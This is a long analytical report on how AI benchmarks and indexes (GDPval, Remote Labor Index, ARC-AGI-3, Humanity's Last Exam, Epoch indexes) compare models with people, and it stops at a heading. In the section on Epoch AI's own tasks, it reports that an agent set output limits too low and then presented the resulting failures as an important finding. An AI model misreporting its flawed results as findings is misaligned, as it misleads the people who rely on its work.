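Prunty and colleagues rate the demands of each question to avoid assuming that a human test measures the same thing in a machine. They admit that the same problem arises when employees describe their work, because employees can describe only what it demands of people. A programmer may need planning to write code that an AI produces largely by pattern matching. They say that only results from actual use can show where employees' descriptions don't apply to AI.

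The objection casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. An AI that can't recall what a user said yesterday lacks an ability that people have, whichever theory of intelligence is right. But if an AI passes a memory test, it may have a general ability or only be good at that test.

### Combining the ten scores

GPT-5's ten scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30) don't determine a single total, even if all of them are right.

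| Aggregation rule | Result for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 57 |
| Median | 50 |
| Share of domains with full marks | 20 |
| Lowest score | 0 |

Averaging the domain scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory storage would get 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

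Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the trade-off adjustable with the generalised mean. For n scores, this is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, the four results are 50, 30, 18 and 10.

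Fourati averages the generalised mean over values of p between −1 and 1. The result, which Fourati regards as a measure of coherence, is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5's ordinary mean is 58% in the version of the scores Fourati used.

One of Fourati's intermediate figures is a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with 0.000001. Repeating the calculation with the ten scores above shows how much the result depends on the replacement value.

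| Value used in place of zero (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

The middle row is close to Fourati's 16% and 24%, and slightly different domain scores probably explain the remaining difference. Fourati's equation uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which the same tiny number would give a geometric mean of about 10. The paper's text describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero. No memory test could distinguish a score of one in a million from zero, so the 16% isn't a meaningful measurement. The coherence measure is less sensitive to the floor, but a floor of one percentage point still raises it by more than half.

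The same problem occurs within individual domains. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Combining the same scores with Fourati's weighted geometric mean gives 19%, and the result would be zero if the method didn't replace zeros with a small positive value.

The coherence measure also rises steeply when a system's worst domain improves. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. With the ten scores above, the ordinary mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the coherence measure from 23% to about 54%. Fourati considers this appropriate because a weak faculty can hold back all the others. That may be true of running a project for a month, but it hardly applies to translating a letter, which an AI can do well without remembering anything from the day before.

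Fourati argues that 24% is the more realistic figure because GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. This is weak support because benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tests, and someone who preferred the ordinary mean could look for a test on which GPT-5 scored 58%.

The right value of p depends on how the work combines abilities. If each task needs one ability, the ordinary mean gives the average result, provided the weights are right. If every task needs all ten, a low p makes more sense. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean for their suitability scores but treat p as the employer's decision. They found that changing p mostly swapped the ranks of systems with close scores. None of these means is the chance that an AI beats a person at a task.

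### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single score can also be made from benchmark results, without any theory of mental abilities, but few models are tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop using a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts their results on one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to an overview by Epoch AI.

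The index treats a model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1, as depending on three numbers:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Models tested on several benchmarks show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty, because if the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second must be harder. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit all the known scores.

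Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should get 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A later model is tested only on the harder benchmark and gets 50%, so its capability is 160. The formula predicts that it would have got 88% on the easier benchmark.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation includes no human results, so a score of 150 means that a model is about as capable as GPT-5, but doesn't show whether it is better or worse than an office worker. Epoch AI says that a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's.

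Adding people to the index would not be straightforward, because it measures how hard a test is for language models. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), a short analysis by Epoch AI, explains that the method compares language models with one another. A volunteer could get a score by taking four benchmarks, the minimum for a model. But a clock-reading test might be harder for models than a mathematics exam and far easier for most people, so no single capability score could fit those people's results on both tests.

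The index is much more useful for tracking AI progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Small differences in rank are less reliable. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but their 90% uncertainty ranges overlap. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

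The ranking of models also depends on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but recalculate a model's capability from its results in that field alone. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead with 167. Anthropic's Claude models have usually done better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than expected from their general scores, though the gap in mathematics may have been narrowing by May 2026.

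Epoch AI scales its mathematics and programming indexes so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 on both. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in programming therefore show that its lead over those older models is larger in mathematics. They don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in absolute terms, or how it compares with mathematicians or programmers.

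A model can lead the general index and still fall short of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, including the two at the top of the index. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic work, coding and reasoning, also ranks models against each other. Its rankings can change when Artificial Analysis changes the tests. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the software company Vellum reported scores of 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis had the two models level on a revised version of the index, and the revision probably explains the change.

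In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, against a median of 40 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also reports that the model averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, making it one of the slowest and most expensive on the list. Anthropic's earlier model, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7 in early September, but on a different version of the index, so the two scores don't show that the newer model is worse.

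## Tests sampled from paid work

The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes rank models against each other. To compare models with workers, researchers can take tasks from real jobs and have people who know the work judge the results. The tasks may come from a country's wage statistics, a freelance marketplace or one employer's to-do list, and the choice greatly affects the score. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test and 6% in another.

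### GDPval

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product (GDP). According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company started with the nine industries that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each, it looked for the five mainly knowledge-based occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation qualified as knowledge work if at least 60% of its tasks in O\*NET involved no physical work. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives.

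Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on things they produce at work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. The professional who wrote each task also completed it. Another from the same occupation then compared that work with the AI's, without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's as better, as good or worse. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was rated better or as good.

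OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations, but not to weight them. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as registered nurses, a far larger profession. The nurses' tasks are also limited to work a model can hand in, such as a care plan, so a high score on them only measures how well a model does a nurse's paperwork.

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
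| GPT-5 | 38.8% | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | By February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | By February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

The two launch figures are from CoinGeek and cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. OpenAI designed and ran the test, so it is mildly reassuring that a competitor's model scored highest at launch. By April, OpenAI was reporting 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

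A win-or-tie rate counts every tie in favor of the side it describes. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%. Its win-or-tie rate was therefore 71%, while the professionals' was 50%. Splitting the ties equally gives the model about 60%. GPT-5.5 lost only 15% of its comparisons, so it won far more often than it lost unless ties were extremely common. That is superhuman performance on this task mix, compared with experienced practitioners.

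GPT-5.5 is also the newest model with a published win-or-tie rate. By then, the test had little room left to show improvement. With 220 tasks, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so GPT-5.5 was not clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 or the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 82.3%.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results from GDPval-AA instead, a version that Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. Brand and Burnham explain that its AI judge compares models' work only with other models' work, not with the professionals'. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494. By the usual Elo formula, the judge should prefer the newer model's work about 81% of the time. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 would beat a professional.

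### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI drew their tasks from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. Brand and Burnham report that all the freelancers had worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork and earned at least $23,000 there.

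The projects include a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, an arrangement of a song for particular instruments, and interior designs for a flat. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long projects raised the mean to 29 hours. The median price was $200.

Judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. Three judges assess each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale AI reports that the judges agree 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

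At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and more than a third involved missing pieces, such as a video that stopped early. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Scale AI's leaderboard doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which might do considerably better.

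Part of the rise came from giving the agents more time, better software and more money. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget was spent. The budget also rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Comparing 2.5% with 15.8% therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. But Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even with many of the improvements to the software and time limit, so much of the rise came from the newer models.

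Human judging is slow and expensive, so the researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. They then tried it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge could make such a mistake. A client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model would notice, but an AI judge that isn't good at using 3D software might not.

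### 85% and 6% for the same model

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, experts compared its work with a professional's and counted it as a success if it was at least as good. Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests in February 2026, along with APEX-Agents, the data company Mercor's test of work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

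| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 480, written by experts and made harder for models | 240 real freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than it needs | Only what the task needs |
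| Judge | Experts | An AI with a rubric | Experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the difference in results. The freelance projects take people about four times as long on average, and Brand and Burnham think this is part of the reason. But the Center for AI Safety later found that agents' success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three sets, and the best model still failed 70% of them.

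File types are a much better explanation. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a judge could assess by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards design and video. To make a 3D model of a ring, an agent has to operate specialised software, look at the result and notice if the prongs are wrong. AI systems were weak at several kinds of visual work in 2026, and a project like this requires visual work at every step, while a spreadsheet requires much less. The agents' early successes on the index also support this explanation, because they included report writing and looking up data, which are close to what GDPval tests. The other successes were mostly sound effects, separating vocals from music, and images such as logos, for which the agents had special tools or could write code.

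The software made this worse. A freelancer would have used Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, but neither runs on Linux, the operating system on the agents' desktop. The agents had to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. Some early agents also relied on a separate video generator that had trouble drawing text.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give an agent everything it needs and almost nothing else, so the amount of context doesn't explain the difference in their scores. Extra context probably helps explain the low scores on APEX-Agents, where the agent has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, as a junior banker would. But Mercor's task writers also used AI to make the tasks harder, so it's difficult to say how much of the 70% failure rate comes from having to search through these files.

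The last difference is what the judges decide. GDPval's graders choose between two pieces of work, so an AI can win with a flawed report if the professional's report is worse. In the Remote Labor Index, the work has to be at least as good as the freelancer's and also acceptable to a client, so a truncated video fails even if its first half looks good. Brand and Burnham add that it isn't clear what OpenAI does to make graders judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 led partly because of its formatting and slide layouts.

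Most of the gap probably comes from what the AI has to produce, not from how strictly the work is judged. Someone who preferred the AI's report to an experienced professional's would usually accept it as well. Stricter judging might lower GPT-5.5's score from 85% to, say, 70%, but it probably wouldn't lower the score for the same documents to 6%. Grading one set of work under both rules would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

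Neither score estimates how much paid work AI can do. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and overrepresents visual work. GDPval covers a wider range of jobs, but only the parts that a professional could write up as a self-contained assignment. Which score is more relevant to a business depends on the kind of work it does.

### Agents' Last Exam and GDPx

Agents' Last Exam tests long professional workflows in 55 fields. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no human score alongside them, so the results only compare models with each other, and even that comparison is unreliable. OpenAI's score for Claude Fable 5 rose from 40.5% in July to 48.7% in September, although the model had not changed. That 8.2-point rise is larger than Astra's 5.7-point lead over Sol. The September figures are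 each model's best result at any effort level, which may explain the rise.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions to its reports on chips and AI, released GDPx in November 2026. The *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks, supplied by 14 specialist data companies, in 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

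Those scores were out of date within a month. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the failures are refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic run safety filters that block certain requests about hacking or biology, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues think it is defensible to count refusals either way, and they publish a second ranking that leaves out the three fields where they occur. Refusals should count as failures when the claim is about what a customer can get done, but not when it is about ability.

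The low scores are also partly due to the test's design. SemiAnalysis wanted a test that would still separate the best models a year from now, and in finance and law an agent gets no credit for a task unless it gets everything right. Nearly every model scored exactly zero in both fields at launch. People might fail most of the tasks too, and SemiAnalysis reports no human scores with its rankings, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 19.3% doesn't show whether it is better or worse than the people who do this work.

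### Which jobs should count

SemiAnalysis deliberately rejected OpenAI's method when it chose the 11 fields for GDPx. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable AI earns back its cost many times over. They call it "a mistake" to base a test on shares of GDP or the O\*NET catalogue, because much of such a test covers work where nobody will pay for the best models. They make the same complaint about Agents' Last Exam. GDPx intentionally leaves out government, real estate and insurance, the first two of which supply 10 of GDPval's 44 occupations.

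This is a sensible way to build a test for investors, or for anyone choosing a model for chip design. It also avoids GDPval's problem of having little left to measure. Kan and colleagues point out that GDPval was built when agents barely existed, and its single-prompt tasks look easy for systems that can work for a day.

Weighting fields by expected AI revenue is the wrong way to check a claim about most paid work. The claim is about the work people do now, and property managers count toward it even if an AI company can't make money from them. The SemiAnalysis weights also depend on a forecast of where revenue will come from, while wages are already on record. If the forecast is wrong, the test includes the wrong fields. Kan and colleagues say they were pleasantly surprised that the rankings matched their own impressions of the models, but that match doesn't show whether they chose the right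 fields.

Reweighting the fields also wouldn't remove the difference between the two tests' results. GDPval includes lawyers and financial managers too, but its tasks are so different from the other test's that the same fields can produce high scores in one and zeros in the other.

### Epoch AI's own work

A single employer can test whether AI can do the jobs in its own office without needing a set of tasks that represents the whole economy. Epoch AI has been trying this since an early experiment in which its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people there had done. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

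The larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, has tasks in five categories of work that staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Agents have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task has a rubric, a checklist of what Epoch AI expects from its own staff, and a score of 100% means the organisation would be happy to hand the task over to an agent.

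In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. All of the work would have needed revision or been unusable if an employee had submitted it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested in November, also fell short.

Meeting 65% of a rubric can mean doing much less than 65% of the job, partly because the items on a checklist aren't equally hard. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. For example, a task might have 20 items, 13 that take an employee 15 minutes each and seven that take two hours each. An AI that gets only the 13 easy ones right has met 65% of the rubric but done 19% of the work, or 3¼ hours out of 17¼. If an employee then needs two hours to check everything, the AI has saved an hour and a quarter.

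One failed item can also make the whole piece of work unusable. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what the models could do. Epoch AI couldn't publish work with that error, even if the write-up was clear, the charts correct and the code tidy.

In a less dramatic failure, Fable 5.1 designed a graphic cluttered with far more information than a reader could take in, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style. The human designer made a simple chart. As in Mollick's trials, the agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

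In a separate study, MIT researchers had AI work graded from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits, and 9 meant "superior". By late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, as reported in Fortune (2026), but their chance of reaching a 9 never exceeded 50%. The 65% is a much better result than the same figure from Epoch AI because it counts whole tasks that were ready to use. The leading models in Epoch AI's test averaged 65% without finishing any task to the required standard.

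Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task makes sense for a test meant to track what AI can't do yet, but it lowers the number of tasks that AI could take over from one to zero. An organisation that keeps removing such tasks could report for years that no model meets its standard, even while AI took over more and more of its work.

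Epoch AI is also a small research organisation with unusually demanding work, and its own staff decide what counts as good. A rubric score of 100% may be a higher standard than its employees meet on an ordinary day. Even so, this test comes closer than the others to an employer's actual decision, and the employer decided against the AI systems.

### Work that no digital sample includes

All of these tests exclude tasks an AI can't do on a computer, which make up a large part of the economy. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, at least in limited settings, and that the tasks robots can do take up 34% of working hours. If those tasks also account for three quarters of the hours spent on physical work, then physical work takes up roughly 45% of all working hours (34 ÷ 0.75).

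Anthropic also finds that about 80% of working time goes to tasks that either robots or language models could do to some extent. The other 20% is physical work that robots can't do yet (about 11 points, from 45 − 34) and work that depends heavily on dealing with people (about 9 points).

| Kind of work | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| Physical, and robots can do it in some settings | 34% |
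| Physical, and robots can't do it | about 11% |
| Not physical, but highly interpersonal | about 9% |
| Not physical, and language models can do it to some extent | about 46% |

On this estimate, a digital test can represent a little under half of paid work. An AI that beat practitioners at all of that work would also have to beat them at some physical or interpersonal work to be ahead on most working hours. The 46% is the 80% minus the 34%, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that robots could do three quarters of physical work, measured in hours, but the two middle rows do. If robots could do 85% instead, physical work would be 40% of the total, the part beyond robots would fall to about 6%, and the interpersonal row would rise to about 14%. The table also sorts each task into one row, when many tasks are partly physical and partly not, so the estimate is too rough to put much weight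 on the difference between 46% and 50%.

Including robots does not yet make AI superhuman across most tasks. Being able to do a task in a controlled setting falls far short of doing it better than a warehouse worker, and Anthropic finds that robots compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

If the claim covers only work that isn't physical, however, the last row makes up 46 of the remaining 55 points, or about 84%. GDPval and the others can provide substantial evidence about that claim if they sample the 84% fairly.

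These tests don't cover all of paid work, because even office jobs involve dealing with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that required talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service. GDPval includes customer service, but its tasks end with something written. In one, a government employee answers a question about a retirement savings plan by email, which doesn't test whether an AI system could help an angry caller who doesn't know which form they need.

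These tests also leave out long-running responsibilities. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent one set of instructions and grade one set of results. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that clients can only judge later, such as improving a website's position in search results. GDPval's tasks already specify what to produce. OpenAI acknowledges this gap with the example of a lawyer, who may have to talk with a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

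A list of occupations doesn't show the size of this gap, because people don't carry out a long responsibility in a separate block of hours. A project manager's week consists of emails, schedules and budgets, and an AI might do each of them better than the manager. But the employer also pays the manager to remember in June what the supplier promised in March. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI systems scored perfectly on the three tests they reviewed, people would still plan, delegate and check the work, much as programmers had begun to do by early 2026.

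## Tests chosen because machines fail them or people find them easy

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index base their tasks on paid work. Some other well-known tests keep only questions that AI systems got wrong or that people got right. This helps compare models, since a question that every model can answer doesn't show which model is better. But it also partly determines the score in advance.

### Fifty questions out of a thousand

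Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions. An AI model answers 950 correctly, and people answer 900 correctly. The writer then keeps only the 50 questions that the model missed. People get 45 of these right, the same 90% as before. On the published test, the model scores 0% and people score 90%, although the model did better on the full 1,000.

If the same model takes the 50-question test again, it will probably score above zero, because some of its misses were bad luck. Suppose it always gets 870 of the original questions right, always misses 30, and gets the other 100 right 80% of the time, for an average of 950 right. Its 50 misses are then the 30 it always misses and 20 of the uncertain ones. On a second try, it should get 16 of those 20 right, raising its score from 0% to 32%.

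The short test also exaggerates progress. If a new model answers 37 of the 50 questions correctly and still gets the other 950 right, the published score rises from 0% to 74%, while the score on the original 1,000 questions rises from 95% to 98.7%.

Keeping only questions that are easy to grade tends to overstate what AI systems can do, because they usually do best where answers are easy to check. Suppose a job has 400 checkable tasks and 600 others, and an AI gets 90% of the first group and 40% of the second right. It succeeds at 60% of the job but would score 90% on a test made only from the checkable tasks.

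A single test can have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of this kind. Subject experts around the world wrote questions with short answers that are easy to check, and the organisers rejected those that the leading models of the time could answer. According to *ReThinker* (2026), the text-only questions cover more than 100 academic disciplines, and 45% of them are mathematics. Most models scored below 10% at first.

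| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% with tools |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% with tools |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% with tools |

The January score comes from a University of Sydney article (2026), the August score from Artificial Analysis, both September scores from OpenAI, and the November score from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Tools can raise a score considerably. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5 scores 63.8% with tools, about eight points more than Artificial Analysis found.

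Rejecting the questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 submitted questions. A model answers all 20 correctly but is marked wrong, and it misses 30 of the other 980. The test keeps these 50 questions. Faulty questions were 2% of the submissions but are 40% of the test, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 60%.

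Humanity's Last Exam contains many mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, which found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers reported these to the organisers. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), cites this estimate.

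These mistakes make the exam's human score hard to believe. *ReThinker* gives human experts an average above 90%. Nobody is an expert in 100 disciplines, so this would have to be a team score, like the 90% on MMLU. But a physicist who answered all 99 of the reviewed questions correctly would match the official answer on at most 83 (84%).

For the same reason, Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% may be closer than it looks to the highest score a model can legitimately get. It's hard to say how close, because neither estimate of the error rate covers mathematics, the largest subject.

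The University of Sydney article argues that developers are essentially preparing models for this particular test, so higher scores only mean that models have become better at it. That could well explain some of the rise, but it can't explain all of it, because models have also improved on problems they couldn't have been prepared for, such as the 50 physics calculations without public answers, of which Astra got 49 right.

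### How ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 contest. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

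*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which ARC Prize introduced the benchmark, reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that most people could solve each game. Many games did have six or more successful players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

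The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level an AI finishes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished that level. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the attempt. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An AI gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline, which can make up for slower levels in the same game, but the total can't go above 100%.

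The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is a higher standard than a typical person would meet. If three of the ten people finished a level, the median of those three is the second-best result out of ten. This makes it more impressive that Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

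### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that preserves its reasoning.

OpenAI had explained in July why the harness matters so much. The standard harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and long histories summarised instead of cut, its score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

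According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, so that it can compare models fairly. It also had good reason to distrust harnesses. A team at Duke University had built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Scores from a harness like that mostly reflect how well its designers understood certain games.

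The adapter used for Astra is different because it contains nothing about the games and only preserves and condenses what the model has already worked out. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. OpenAI didn't use it for Astra's 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for putting that score next to a rival's score from the standard harness. The 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier and would presumably have done much worse if they hadn't.

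The format may also have contributed to the very low scores in spring. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers wrote five games that imitated the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the real test, cleared every level of all five. The imitations may have been easier, since some of the original puzzles are spatial and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce them in text. ARC Prize doesn't think the grids held models back, because models could solve some games in grid form once they had the right strategy. But the 0.4% score didn't mean the model was unable to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

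By late November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Many smaller models still scored in single digits (Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.8% in October), so only some AI systems can now solve these games.

### Humanity's First Exam

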